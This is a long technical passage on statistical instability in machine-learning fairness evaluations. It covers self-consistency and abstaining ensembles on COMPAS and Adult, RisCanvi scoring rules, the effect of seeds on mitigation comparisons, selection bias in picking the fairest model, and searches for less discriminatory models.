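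The instability matters to anyone judging a published benchmark result, whatever causes it, because a false positive gap measured on one forest trained on COMPAS may be more than 10 points away from the average gap of 9 points.

An evaluator could apply Jordan's correction to each group to separate real differences between the models from test-sampling error. The correction requires the fraction of models that misclassify each person, which the group averages don't include. Those individual results are also central to Cooper's doctoral thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which presents the study as evidence that some people's predictions depend largely on which examples happened to be in the training data.

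## Checking whether individual predictions are stable

Even if every model that a bank's training process could produce has a fairness gap of zero, the models may make errors on different people. The bank would then reject different creditworthy applicants depending on which model it happened to train.

Only some people in COMPAS have predictions that depend on which training sample is drawn. When Cooper and colleagues trained logistic regressions on different bootstrap samples, the models all made the same prediction for one defendant but split evenly on another. The second defendant's prediction would depend entirely on which model a court used.

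### Self-consistency

Cooper and colleagues measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same learning process give a person the same prediction. To estimate it, an evaluator trains B models and counts how many predict negative (B₀) and how many predict positive (B₁) for that person. The models form B(B − 1)/2 pairs. A pair disagrees if it contains one model from each side, so B₀ × B₁ pairs disagree. Therefore:

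self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

With 101 models there are 5,050 pairs.

| Split of the 101 models | Pairs that disagree | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 51 to 50 | 2,550 | 0.495 |
| 70 to 31 | 2,170 | 0.570 |
| 86 to 15 | 1,290 | 0.745 |
| 87 to 14 | 1,218 | 0.759 |
| 90 to 11 | 990 | 0.804 |
| 101 to 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scale runs from about 0.5 to 1, and a prediction on which 70 of the 101 models agree still scores close to the bottom. Cooper and colleagues use 0.75 as their threshold for a stable prediction, which requires at least 87 models to agree.

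Self-consistency doesn't depend on the person's recorded label, so a stable prediction isn't necessarily correct. If all 101 models wrongly predict that someone will reoffend, that person's self-consistency is still 1. Leaving out the label can be useful when the labels themselves are doubtful, as with arrests.

### How stable predictions are on COMPAS and Adult

With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the test defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, so for each of them at least 19 of the 101 forests predicted a different outcome from the majority. For nearly a quarter of the defendants, the forests were split almost evenly. On Adult, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9.

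The type of model matters as much as the dataset. The table below gives the percentage of people whose self-consistency fell below 0.75.

| | Logistic regression | Random forests | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, non-white | 23.2 | 53.9 | 62.3 |
| COMPAS, white | 22.1 | 53.6 | 64.2 |
| Adult, women | 1.8 | 11.2 | 18.2 |
| Adult, men | 4.4 | 28.4 | 37.7 |

Whether a prediction is stable depends on both the person and the learning process. Many defendants who would get an unstable prediction from a random forest would get a stable one from a logistic regression. Logistic regressions also had the lowest average error on both datasets. The forests probably overfitted, since their accuracy on COMPAS was in the mid-90s on their training records but only about 64% on the test set. The bootstrap may also exaggerate the forests' instability.

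To compare groups, Cooper and colleagues use the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the area between two cumulative curves. In practice, they find the fraction of each group at or below each of the 51 values that self-consistency can have with 101 models, then average the absolute differences between the groups. For random forests, the average difference was 0.007 (0.7 percentage points) between racial groups on COMPAS and 0.127 (12.7 points) between men and women on Adult, where men had the less stable predictions. Because 23 of the 51 values lie below 0.6, the average gives a lot of weight to the least stable predictions.

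*On Fairness and Stability* offers several other measures that an evaluator can compute for each group:

- **Label stability** is the difference between the number of positive and negative predictions for a person, without its sign, divided by the number of models. A 90 to 11 split gives 79/101, or 0.78.
- **Jitter** is the fraction of people on whom two models disagree, averaged over all pairs of models. It equals 1 minus the group's mean self-consistency.
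- **The standard deviation and inter-quantile range** describe how much a person's predicted probability varies between models.

Label stability and jitter reflect only changes in the final prediction. A probability that moves between 0.49 and 0.51 changes the prediction, but one that moves between 0.6 and 0.9 does not. On COMPAS, models with about the same inter-quantile range had quite different amounts of jitter, so it is worth reporting one measure of how much the probabilities vary and one of how often the predictions change.

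These measures can also conflict with the usual fairness gaps. The researchers trained six types of model, 200 of each, on bootstrap samples of the Folktables employment task for Georgia. Neural networks and random forests were both about 82% accurate.

| Women minus men, in percentage points | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter | +3.7 | +1.5 |
| Positive predictions | +2.9 | +14.5 |
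| False positive rate | +4.9 | +10.5 |

The neural network had smaller gaps in its predictions, but it was among the least stable models overall and especially unstable for women. An evaluator who looked only at the gaps would prefer it without knowing about its instability. On COMPAS, jitter differed between racial groups by less than 2.5 points for all six model types, which agrees with the small distance Cooper and colleagues found.

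### Ensembling with abstention

An ordinary majority vote gives everyone a prediction, even when the models split 51 to 50 and two more models could reverse the result. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the ensemble abstain, which means that it makes no prediction for that person. The simple form works as follows:

1. Draw 101 bootstrap samples and train one model on each.
2. Collect the 101 predictions for a new person and compute the person's self-consistency.
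3. If it is at least 0.75, give the majority prediction. Otherwise, abstain.

In the two-stage form, which they call super ensembling, each of the 101 voters is itself a majority vote of 51 models. This makes the voters steadier, so the ensemble abstains less often. For example, suppose 60% of single models predict positive for someone. That person's self-consistency is about 0.52, so the simple form abstains. If the 51 models in each smaller ensemble voted independently, about 93% of those ensembles would predict positive. Self-consistency would rise to about 0.87, and the person would get a prediction. (The 51 models share an outer bootstrap sample, so the real effect is weaker.)

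Yet two out of five single models disagree about this person. Cooper and colleagues criticise an earlier abstention method because a majority decision can be reliable but still arbitrary if the majority is slim. The same objection applies to the first stage of their own two-stage method.

The table shows their results for random forests on Adult. Each error rate here is the number of errors divided by the number of people in the group who received a prediction.

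| | Single forests (average) | Simple | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction, women | – | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| No prediction, men | – | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Overall error, women | 9.0% | 4.2% | 6.6% |
| Overall error, men | 21.2% | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| False negative share, women | 5.3% | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| False negative share, men | 11.6% | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| Difference in false negative shares | 6.3 points | 4.1 points | 5.8 points |

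Both forms reduced errors for men and women. The simple form roughly halved the overall error and narrowed the difference in false negative shares by about a third. These figures describe ensembles that someone could use, unlike the average over single forests.

The simple form abstained on hard cases, where the average error was close to 40%, compared with 17% over the whole test set. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because when models split evenly on a person, half of them must be wrong, whatever the label is.

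Abstention also raises measured stability because of how it is scored. Cooper and colleagues count an abstention as agreeing with both predictions, so abstaining can never lower self-consistency. When they compare groups, they leave out differences at self-consistency levels below 0.75. In the simple form, this scoring alone reduced the distance between men and women on Adult from 0.127 to 0.063, since the underlying forests were the same. The two-stage form reduced it to 0.014, partly because the voting models were more stable.

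Chance can also affect who meets the threshold. If 86% of all possible models would agree about someone, a sample of 101 will include the required 87 agreeing models only about half the time. So one ensemble may give the person a prediction while another gives none, though this is a milder inconsistency than opposite predictions.

### The gap after the hard cases are gone

The error rates cover everyone in the test set before abstention, but afterwards they cover only the people for whom the models' predictions tended to agree. The change in the gap therefore reflects both better predictions and a different population.

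The published figures contain enough information to separate these effects on Adult. The fraction of women with high incomes was 11.4% in the whole test set but only 7.6% among women who got a prediction from the simple form. For men, it fell from 31.7% to 26.3%. Combined with the abstention rates, these figures show roughly what happened to everyone with a high income:

| Outcome under the simple form | High-income women | High-income men |
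|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted high | 32% | 42% |
| Wrongly predicted low | 27% | 17% |
| No prediction | 41% | 41% |

For single forests, the false negative rate was about 10 points higher for women than for men. Among the people who still get a prediction, the simple form misses 46% of the women (27 out of 59) and 29% of the men (17 out of 59), so the gap has grown to about 17 points even though the difference in shares shrank. For the two-stage form, the gap is still about 10 points.

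The table also shows that comparing whole groups can mislead. Women's predictions look more stable because the simple form abstained on far fewer women than men, but most women in Adult have low incomes that are easy to predict. Among people with high incomes, women were as likely as men to get no prediction. Measures of stability for each group should therefore be broken down by label, as error rates are.

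Someone still has to decide the remaining cases, which include 41% of the high-income people in each group. If human reviewers missed the same fraction of high-income women as of high-income men, the final gap in false negative rates would again be 10 points, even if the reviewers made no mistakes. To remove the gap, they would have to miss high-income men about 24 points more often than high-income women.

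The gap in false positive rates improved more clearly, falling from about 10 points to 4 among people who got a prediction. But the simple form abstained on 23% of low-income men and only 7% of low-income women. If reviewers wrongly classified 40% of the low-income people without a prediction as high-income, the final gap would return to about 9 points.

The gap in errors between groups can grow even when abstention rates are equal. On COMPAS, the simple form with random forests abstained on 54% of both racial groups, but the difference in false positive shares grew from 2.0 to 3.2 points and the difference in false negative shares from 0.9 to 3.7. When the shares are converted to rates, the gap in false negative rates grew from about 12 points to about 27. Among defendants who got a prediction, the ensembles wrongly predicted that 27% of non-white reoffenders and 54% of white reoffenders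 would not reoffend.

Cooper and colleagues anticipate the objection about unequal abstention, and argue that abstaining more for one group, and leaving those decisions to another process, is better than making less accurate and more arbitrary predictions for that group. They add that large differences in abstention were rare in their experiments, and that the models would have been wrong about many of the people they abstained on. They accept that frequent abstention isn't workable in some applications, and say that the threshold should depend on the task.

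This is a reasonable defence of abstention as a way to avoid arbitrary decisions, if the other process is better. It doesn't show that abstention makes the whole system fairer, because the experiments didn't include the other process. It also doesn't account for the change in population, which widened the gap on COMPAS even though abstention rates were equal. An evaluator should report how often the ensemble abstains for each group and label, and measure the final gap on everyone after the remaining decisions are made.

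### Choosing which cases to send to a person

Votes are a crude guide to which predictions need review. If every model gives someone a 51% probability of a positive label, they all predict positive, and self-consistency is 1. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, propose a score based on the probabilities instead:

score = |average probability − 0.5| − average change under small perturbations

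Each case's score is the ensemble's margin minus the average change in its models' probabilities. The margin is the difference between the average probability and 0.5. To measure the change, the system slightly alters the input's numerical representation many times and records how much each model's probability moves. If the average probability is 0.80 and the average change is 0.08, the score is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. The system sends a case to a human expert if its score is below a chosen threshold.

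Models can agree on a mistake, so a case with a high score can still be wrong. Banerjee and colleagues measured how many of the ensemble's errors went unreviewed. In one test, they fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning, using different random seeds, and kept 100 versions with similar accuracy. The share of errors that went unreviewed was about 40% with a single model, 25% with an ensemble of three, and 15% with all 100. Ten models were enough for most of the improvement.

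These results assume that the expert always gives the correct label, which is a strong assumption for decisions such as parole or lending. The models also differed only in their training seeds, so the score wasn't tested on changes in the training data. As with abstention, a fairness evaluation needs to check how many people from each group go to review and what happens to them there.

### RisCanvi, where most models agreed

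Predictions of reoffending don't have to be as unstable as they are on COMPAS. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess inmates' risk of returning to prison. They used records of 17,542 releases to build possible replacements for its current model. Each replacement adds up points for features such as previous violence or lack of family support, and predicts a return to prison within five years if the total is high enough.

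They compared 78 of these scoring rules on 1,881 people released in 2019. Nearly 70% got the same prediction from every rule. On average, two randomly chosen rules made the same prediction for 91% of people. The rules weighted the features quite differently, but their predictions differed mostly for people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

Similar accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this much agreement. If r out of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs disagree, so there is most disagreement overall when the errors are spread evenly across people. Singh and Castillo used this to derive the lowest possible average agreement. For a large pool with average error e, it is approximately

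1 − 2e(1 − e)

The initial scoring rules had an error rate of about 35% on the test set. At that rate, agreement could be as low as 54%. The observed agreement was 91%, so the rules tended to make mistakes about the same people.

However, the 91% isn't directly comparable with the results on COMPAS, because Singh and Castillo assembled their pool differently.

| | Bootstrap models on COMPAS | Pool of scoring rules for RisCanvi |
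|---|---|---|
| Training records | A new bootstrap sample for each model | The same records for every rule |
| Why the models differ | Different people in the sample | Different starting points and near-best solutions in a search |
| Which models count | All of them | Only rules with nearly the best training error, small error gaps between groups, and no negative weights for risk factors |

The search began from ten random seeds and looked for rules with smaller gaps among those of similar accuracy. Singh and Castillo suggest that the extra requirements may have increased agreement by excluding many other models. The pool shows whether the choice of rule matters for an institution with one dataset and several acceptable rules, but not what would happen if the institution trained a rule on different releases. A person on whom all 78 rules agree could still get a different prediction after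 retraining. Bootstrapping the Catalan training records and repeating the search would test this.

The type of model may also explain some of the contrast. The scoring rules are linear, and on COMPAS the logistic regressions, which are also linear, were much more stable than the forests.

Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk score from any rule in the pool for the 30% of people on whom the rules disagreed, following the legal principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour. Unlike abstention, this policy gives everyone a prediction. Compared with the average of the initial scoring rules, it reduced the false positive rate from 43.0% to 27.8% but raised the false negative rate from 17.0% to 31.1%. The largest gap between any two groups defined by age, sex or nationality was 0.5 percentage points for false positive rates and 5.9 for false negative rates.

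The policy therefore makes fewer errors that harm inmates and more that harm public safety, as Singh and Castillo acknowledge. Its results also depend on how many rules are in the pool, because adding a rule can lower a person's score but never raise it. An institution that adopted the policy would have to decide in advance how to search for rules and how many to keep.

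## Comparing mitigation methods and selecting a model

To test a mitigation method, a researcher compares models trained with it and without it, and both kinds vary between runs. Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* where comparing one run of each leads to the wrong conclusion. They tested gradient reversal, which trains an image classifier to ignore the protected attribute, and measured bias amplification, which rises when a model ties a class too closely to one group.

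| | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each | 7.8% | 6.1% |
| Average of 16 runs | 7.4% | 8.7% |

The method appears to work in the single runs, but on average it made the bias worse. The 16 runs used the same seed, data, split and settings. They differed because deep-learning software runs parts of a calculation in parallel and can combine the results in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

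Qian and colleagues picked this pair of runs to show what can happen. The runs with gradient reversal had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so if they are normally distributed, about one in six would fall below 7.4%, the average for runs without the method.

The team tested 22 mitigation methods and five baselines on four image datasets. They trained each one 16 times, which gave 432 models, and measured bias in seven ways. In 14 of the 154 comparisons between a method and its baseline, the method was worse on average but at least one of its runs beat a baseline run. A single run could mislead in these comparisons, but the count does not measure how often it would. The methods reduced bias in 103 comparisons, but in 36 of these they also made the bias more variable, and in 54 they lowered accuracy.

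Across 189 results, the largest difference between identical runs was 12.6 points. It came from a method that adds a fairness penalty during training. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, its demographic parity measure ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%. For an ordinary classifier on another dataset, the same measure varied by less than 0.1 points. But small differences can also matter near a legal limit. Two identical runs of another method scored 17.9% and 20.4% on a measure for which a US court case had used a 20% threshold.

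Qian and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on fairness in deep learning from major conferences between 2016 and 2020. Only 11 of them (34.4%) used multiple identical runs to evaluate their methods, and only four came with code that the team could get working.

Changing the seed adds more variation. *Your fairness may vary* (2021), a study of classifiers that detect toxic text, found that changing only the seed could move one language model from one of the best trade-offs between fairness and performance to one of the worst. Its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, while its unfairness score ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

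Some of this variation may come from small test groups. In *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) trained models on notes about intensive-care patients to predict deaths in hospital and 25 medical conditions. They used 1,000 pairs of random seeds, with one seed in each pair for the initial weights and one for the data order. Models with almost the same overall performance differed widely in how well they served each group, especially minorities. But the test set for predicting deaths had only 49 Asian patients. When they cut every group to the size of the smallest, the results for white patients and for men became similarly erratic.

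### Comparing methods on the same splits

Running both methods on the same splits with the same seeds removes some of this noise. The evaluator then analyses the change within each pair of runs. If the two methods' gaps have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation r, then:

variance of the change = s₁² + s₂² − 2r × s₁ × s₂

An unusual test set tends to move both gaps in the same direction, so r is usually positive and pairing makes the change easier to see. Suppose five splits give these signed gaps, in percentage points:

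| Split | Without the method | With the method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| Average | 8 | 6 | −2 |

The usual 95% interval for the average change is −3.2 to −0.8. If the evaluator ignored the pairing, the same figures would give an interval of −6.0 to +2.0, which is too wide to distinguish the method's effect from noise.

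Both intervals assume independent splits, which repeated splits of one dataset are not. A common correction multiplies the variance of the change by

1/(number of splits) + (test records)/(training records)

instead of by 1/(number of splits) alone. For five 80/20 splits, the factor rises from 0.20 to 0.45, and the interval widens to −3.9 to −0.1. With 100 splits the factor is still 0.26, so splitting a small dataset over and over can't replace new data. With a large dataset, an evaluator can run both methods within separate blocks of records and use the usual interval.

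Extra seeds don't count as extra splits. An evaluator who runs 20 seeds on each of five splits should average the results within each split and base the interval on the five averages. Varying only the seed can give a false impression of certainty, as in the college study by McConvey and colleagues.

The comparison should use signed gaps rather than absolute values. Noise inflates small absolute gaps, so a method that completely removed an average gap would seem less effective than it is. In absolute terms, a method that turned a gap of +8 into −8 would seem to have no effect.

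Reporting the spread of the changes also helps. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical risk models, used synthetic data to test methods including Platt scaling, which adjusts predicted probabilities. On average, Platt scaling seemed to make a fairness measure slightly worse. But its effects in individual runs centred near zero, and their spread was several times larger than the average effect.

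Every method needs the same tuning effort, including the baseline. If a researcher tries 50 settings for a new method and only the default for its competitor, the new method has 50 chances to get a good result and the competitor has one. Researchers should also report accuracy alongside the fairness gap, because a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction is useless but has no gap in any error rate.

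A mitigation method should beat simple alternatives that lose the same amount of accuracy. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) describes two from earlier work. The Fairea benchmark changes a model's predictions at random and treats the resulting trade-off between fairness and accuracy as the worst acceptable one. Cruz and Hardt used a stronger comparison, setting a separate cut-off for each group on the outputs of the best available classifiers. They showed that methods that alter the data or the training never achieve a better trade-off.

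### How the test conditions change the ranking

*Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when a benchmark tunes its methods. The study started from the code for *FFB*, which had compared methods under one standard configuration. *FFB* had found that HSIC, a method that penalises statistical dependence on the protected attribute, gave the best overall trade-off. Ganesh and colleagues kept the benchmark's seven mitigation methods and seven tabular datasets but varied the batch size, learning rate and network architecture, along with the seed and the strength of each method.

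On Adult, no method was consistently best. HSIC did best under the original settings, but two other methods matched or beat it under different ones. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the usual leaders failed to train properly, while two methods that had looked mediocre gave good results. HSIC also did less well on COMPAS and German Credit, a weakness that an average over many large datasets had hidden. Ganesh and colleagues suggest this is because HSIC compares people within each batch, and these small datasets used small batches.

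They then kept only each method's best trade-offs, the runs that no other run of that method beat on both fairness and accuracy. Several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on German Credit. They conclude that the choice between methods can often depend on other things, such as training time. On a large census dataset, one competitive method took 6 minutes 50 seconds to train, almost the same as ordinary training, while HSIC took just over 10 minutes.

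The mitigation methods also made individual predictions less stable, some more than others. Among models of similar accuracy on the Adult dataset, the share of people who got different predictions from different models was 17% with ordinary training and between 28% and 47% with the mitigation methods.

This is good evidence that a ranking from one configuration may not hold under others. The near-ties are less convincing, because picking the best of many noisy runs favours lucky ones. On a dataset as small as German Credit, luck could make seven methods look equally good. Testing the chosen models on new people would show how much of the near-tie is due to luck.

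Defrance and colleagues kept the tuning question in the background and varied the definition of the task. They compared ten methods on the five Folktables tasks and a small school dataset, using seven fairness criteria. They also varied two things that benchmarks often leave fixed:

- **How to form the groups.** An evaluator can compare two broad groups, several attributes one at a time, or every combination of attributes.
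- **What the model outputs.** It can give yes-or-no decisions or probability scores.

For each case, they fixed a limit on unfairness and looked for the best performance within it, averaging over five seeds with different splits. This format is useful for an institution that already knows how much unfairness it will tolerate.

The results depended heavily on whether the team judged yes-or-no decisions or scores. On the public health insurance task, the method that sets separate cut-offs for each group was about as accurate as an unadjusted model (78.8%) when it made yes-or-no decisions for two broad groups. But when the team judged fairness and performance on scores, its AUC was about 70%, against 81% for the unadjusted model. (AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The method is designed to produce equal decisions,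 so a test on scores measures something it isn't designed to achieve.

The choice of groups affected the results even without mitigation. The unadjusted model's violation of demographic parity, measured on scores, rose from 0.05 for two broad groups to 0.17 for separate attributes and 0.48 for their combinations. Part of the increase probably comes from noise in the smallest groups.

The school dataset allowed an unusual check on accuracy because it labels 856 students with both their actual results and other people's predictions of those results. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the predictions, which they assumed to be more biased. Fairer models were less accurate when judged against the predictions but more accurate when judged against the actual results. The methods with the best apparent trade-offs did worse against the actual results. The dataset is small, but the result suggests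 that a method's apparent loss of accuracy may come from the benchmark's labels.

### Why the smallest measured gap is too optimistic

Since runs differ, someone could train many models and keep the one with the smallest gap. That model's measured gap will usually be smaller than its true gap, because it is likely to have benefited from chance in the test data.

Suppose an evaluator trains 100 models with an average gap of 10 points. The models' true gaps have a standard deviation τ, and each measurement has its own error with a standard deviation v. If both follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 100 values is on average 2.51 standard deviations below the mean. Then:

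expected measured gap of the winner = 10 − 2.51 × √(τ² + v²)

expected true gap of the winner = 10 − 2.51 × τ² / √(τ² + v²)

The table uses v = 2.2 points, which is roughly the model-specific error in the earlier example with 200 true negatives in one group and 600 in the other.

| True spread between models (τ) | Winner's gap on the data used to choose it | Winner's true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
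| 1 | 3.9 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.6 |

In the first row, all 100 models are equally unfair, yet the search seems to cut the gap by more than half. In the last row, the search does reduce the gap, but less than half of the apparent reduction is real.

A fresh test set corrects this. Its errors are unrelated to the evaluator's choice of model, so on average it gives the true gap in the last column. This works only if the evaluator uses the fresh set once. If they dislike the result and choose another model, the fresh set has become part of the selection. The new measurement also has test-sampling error, so it still needs an interval.

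An evaluator can check in advance whether a search is likely to help. They measure every model's gap on two separate sets of people, each as large as the set they will use to choose a model, and calculate the correlation between the two measurements across models. Under the assumptions above, this correlation is τ² / (τ² + v²), which is also the fraction of the apparent improvement that will remain on new data. It is 0.17 in the second row of the table and 0.45 in the third.

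In most of the clinical tasks that Amir and colleagues tested, a seed's fairness on the validation set had little or no correlation with its fairness on the test set. Choosing seeds for both high performance and small disparities didn't produce a statistically significant improvement. This is what one would expect if most of the apparent differences between seeds were noise.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

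When models do differ in their true gaps, the case for choosing among them deliberately is strong. In a definition quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) used "model multiplicity" for models that are equally accurate on a task but differ in their individual predictions or overall properties. The usual objection that fairness reduces accuracy doesn't apply to a choice between such models.

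Researchers call the collection of similarly accurate models the **Rashomon set**, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, define it by comparison with an existing model. A model f belongs to the set if

loss(f) ≤ (1 + δ) × loss(existing model)

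where loss is the average prediction error and δ is a small tolerance, such as 1%. This differs from the distribution over models that a learning process produces. The Rashomon set has no probabilities, and it can contain models that ordinary training would almost never find.

The common way to explore the set is to retrain from different random starting points and reject any model outside the tolerance, as Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026) explain in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*. Coston and colleagues instead use an algorithm that makes the gap as small or as large as possible while keeping the loss within the limit.

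They used it to audit the commercial COMPAS tool. The candidate models were logistic regressions that used only a defendant's age and number of prior offences and had a training loss within about 1% of the tool's. They trained these models on half of ProPublica's records and measured the differences in average risk score between black and white defendants on the other half.

| Black minus white average score | Smallest in the set | Largest in the set | COMPAS tool |
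|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Defendants who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Defendants who did not reoffend | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

The tool's gap was larger than that of any similarly accurate model in the set, so accuracy couldn't justify it. But among people who did not reoffend, even the model with the smallest gap gave black defendants higher scores on average. Within this simple type of model, the choice of model changed the size of that disparity but not its direction.

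Coston and colleagues also studied 7,414 applications for personal loans at an Australian bank. Defaults could be observed only for the 44.9% of applications that the bank funded, so the team simulated outcomes for all applicants. They then tried to reduce the difference in predicted risk between disadvantaged areas and other areas. Their search reduced the difference while keeping predictive performance similar. Measuring only the funded applicants made the disparities look smaller than they were, so a lender that uses its own loan records to choose a model may be misled.

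### What the search can achieve

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested the simpler approach of retraining. They trained 10,000 models of each type on Adult and German Credit, then repeatedly drew 100, picked the one with the smallest difference in selection rates on an evaluation set, and checked it on a separate test set. The table compares the chosen models with the average of the models searched. Utility here is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate.

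| | Change in gap (points) | Change in utility (points) | How often the chosen model also had the smallest test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision trees | −4.5 | −1.1 | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Adult, random forests (new samples) | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |
| Adult, random forests (new seeds) | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |
| German Credit, decision trees | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1.1% |
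| German Credit, logistic regression | −1.4 | −0.6 | 1.8% |
| German Credit, random forests (new samples) | −0.6 | +0.3 | 1.3% |
| German Credit, random forests (new seeds) | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4% |

On Adult, the search reduced the gap on new people for every type of model, and for random forests it also raised utility. On German Credit, no reduction was statistically significant. Using the evaluation set to find the model with the smallest test gap worked barely better than picking one of the 100 models at random, which would succeed 1% of the time. The German Credit models also had little disparity to remove.

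Laufer and colleagues repeated the search 2,000 times with the same pool of models and the same test set. The significance tests therefore show that the result doesn't depend on which 100 models someone happens to draw, but they don't account for the uncertainty from having a finite test set.

The paper also examines how far such a search could go in principle. A perfectly accurate classifier must have a selection gap if base rates differ, but the two goals conflict only at high accuracy. In the exam example from the start of the report, a perfect classifier would pass 60 students in group A and 20 in group B. A classifier that also passed 40 students in group B who will fail would equalise the selection rates. Its true positive rate would still be 100%, and its false positive rate would be 40 out of 120, or 33%. With equal weights, its utility would be 67%. The original exam classifier has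 a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, for a utility of 60%, so there is a rule with higher utility and no selection gap.

Nobody could build that rule in practice, because it uses the exam results themselves. The calculation only shows that a smaller gap is mathematically possible. Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. However, an algorithm with full information about the population can get very close to the best rule, so NP-hardness is a weak excuse for not searching.

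The most important limit that Laufer and colleagues identify is statistical. With enough freedom, someone can always construct a rule that is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has no gap between groups on another, for example by memorising the right answers in the first and selecting everyone in the second. Good results on existing data therefore can't prove that an alternative is better. Someone suing a firm may also have data on people the model judged after deployment, which the firm lacked when it chose the model. Laufer and colleagues propose that an alternative should count only if one can reasonably expect it to be as accurate and significantly less discriminatory on new people.

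A firm that searches in good faith will also reject some models that later turn out to be fairer. In the experiment with new seeds on Adult, this happened in 70% of searches. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing firms merely for considering and rejecting such a model.

Hays and colleagues tackle the question of when a firm may stop. Their method weighs the cost of training another model against the expected reduction in the gap. After t models, with a chosen failure probability δ, the simplest version bounds that reduction by

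best gap so far × [1 − (1 + (t − 1)/δ)^(−1/(t − 1))]

The part in square brackets is an upper bound on the chance that the next model will beat the best one so far. If the best gap is 10 points and δ is 5%, the bound on the reduction is about 1.1 points after 60 models and 0.1 after 1,000. The firm stops when the bound is too small to justify the cost of another model, and it can show the calculation to a court.

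The bound is cautious because it allows for the next improvement to remove the gap entirely. In experiments on Adult, Folktables and mortgage data, the actual gain from each new model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. Hays and colleagues suggest that a firm should then put its effort into other parts of the process. With finite test data, the guarantee also relies on an assumption about how the chosen model's measured gap overstates its fairness as the search continues. The guarantee covers only the value of further searching, so the firm still needs fresh data to measure the chosen model's gap.

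Retraining explores only part of the Rashomon set, so failing to find a better model this way doesn't show that none exists. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a more direct statistical test. An algorithm counts as a less discriminatory alternative if it is at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair as the current model, and better in at least one of these respects. The null hypothesis is that no such algorithm exists. With a small dataset, failing to reject it is weak evidence that the current model is the best available.

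### A search or a lucky seed?

A bank that trains 100 models and deploys the one with the smallest gap does the same thing as a researcher who runs 100 seeds and publishes the best result. The bank's claim only concerns the model it chose, but readers will apply the researcher's claim to models they train themselves. In the last row of the table on 100 models, the chosen model has a true gap of 6.6 points, whereas a reader who trains one model should expect a gap of 10 points.

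A researcher who trains 100 models and keeps the one with the smallest fairness gap on the validation data can make a valid claim by treating this search as part of the method. The search's results also vary, so the researcher should repeat all of it on several independent splits, test each selected model on new people, and give the baseline the same 100 attempts. Otherwise, a mitigation method may appear to work only because its author tried more models.

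For the same reason, a bank that retrains every year has to search for a new seed each time. Reusing last year's best seed won't help if the data have changed, because the seed has no special connection to fairness.

Anyone who reports a selected model should say how many models they trained, what accuracy they required, which data they used to choose the model, and what gap they found on fresh data. They should also disclose anything else they adjusted to get a small gap, such as the training data order, the groups, or the preprocessing, since these can change the result as much as the seed can.

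## What can be claimed when only one model is available

Retraining isn't always possible. A developer may not be able to afford to train a large model twice, and an outside auditor may have the finished system but not its training data or code. The developer can look for indirect evidence of how much the gap varies between runs. The auditor usually has to limit any claim to that system.

### Using epochs in place of runs

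Ganesh and colleagues propose a substitute for repeated training that needs only one run. A neural network's fairness gap keeps changing from one epoch to the next, even after its accuracy has settled. They measure the gap after each of many late epochs and use the spread of these values to estimate the spread between runs. They base this on their data-order experiments, in which the gap depended mostly on the latest batches. Each late epoch ends with a new random order of batches, just as a new run would.

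They tested the idea on the small income-prediction network from those experiments, comparing the final gaps of 200 runs with the gaps from epochs 100 to 300 of a single run. For any gap size, the fraction of values at or below it differed by at most 7 percentage points between the two sets (p = 0.71). The high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference. With about 200 values in each set, only a difference of about 14 points or more would have been significant at the 5% level. The test also assumes that the values are independent, and gaps from the same run may not be.

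The last 50 epochs of one run also contained a model about as fair as the best of 50 separate runs, for a fiftieth of the training compute. But the team used the test data to find the fairest model, so part of its apparent fairness was probably luck.

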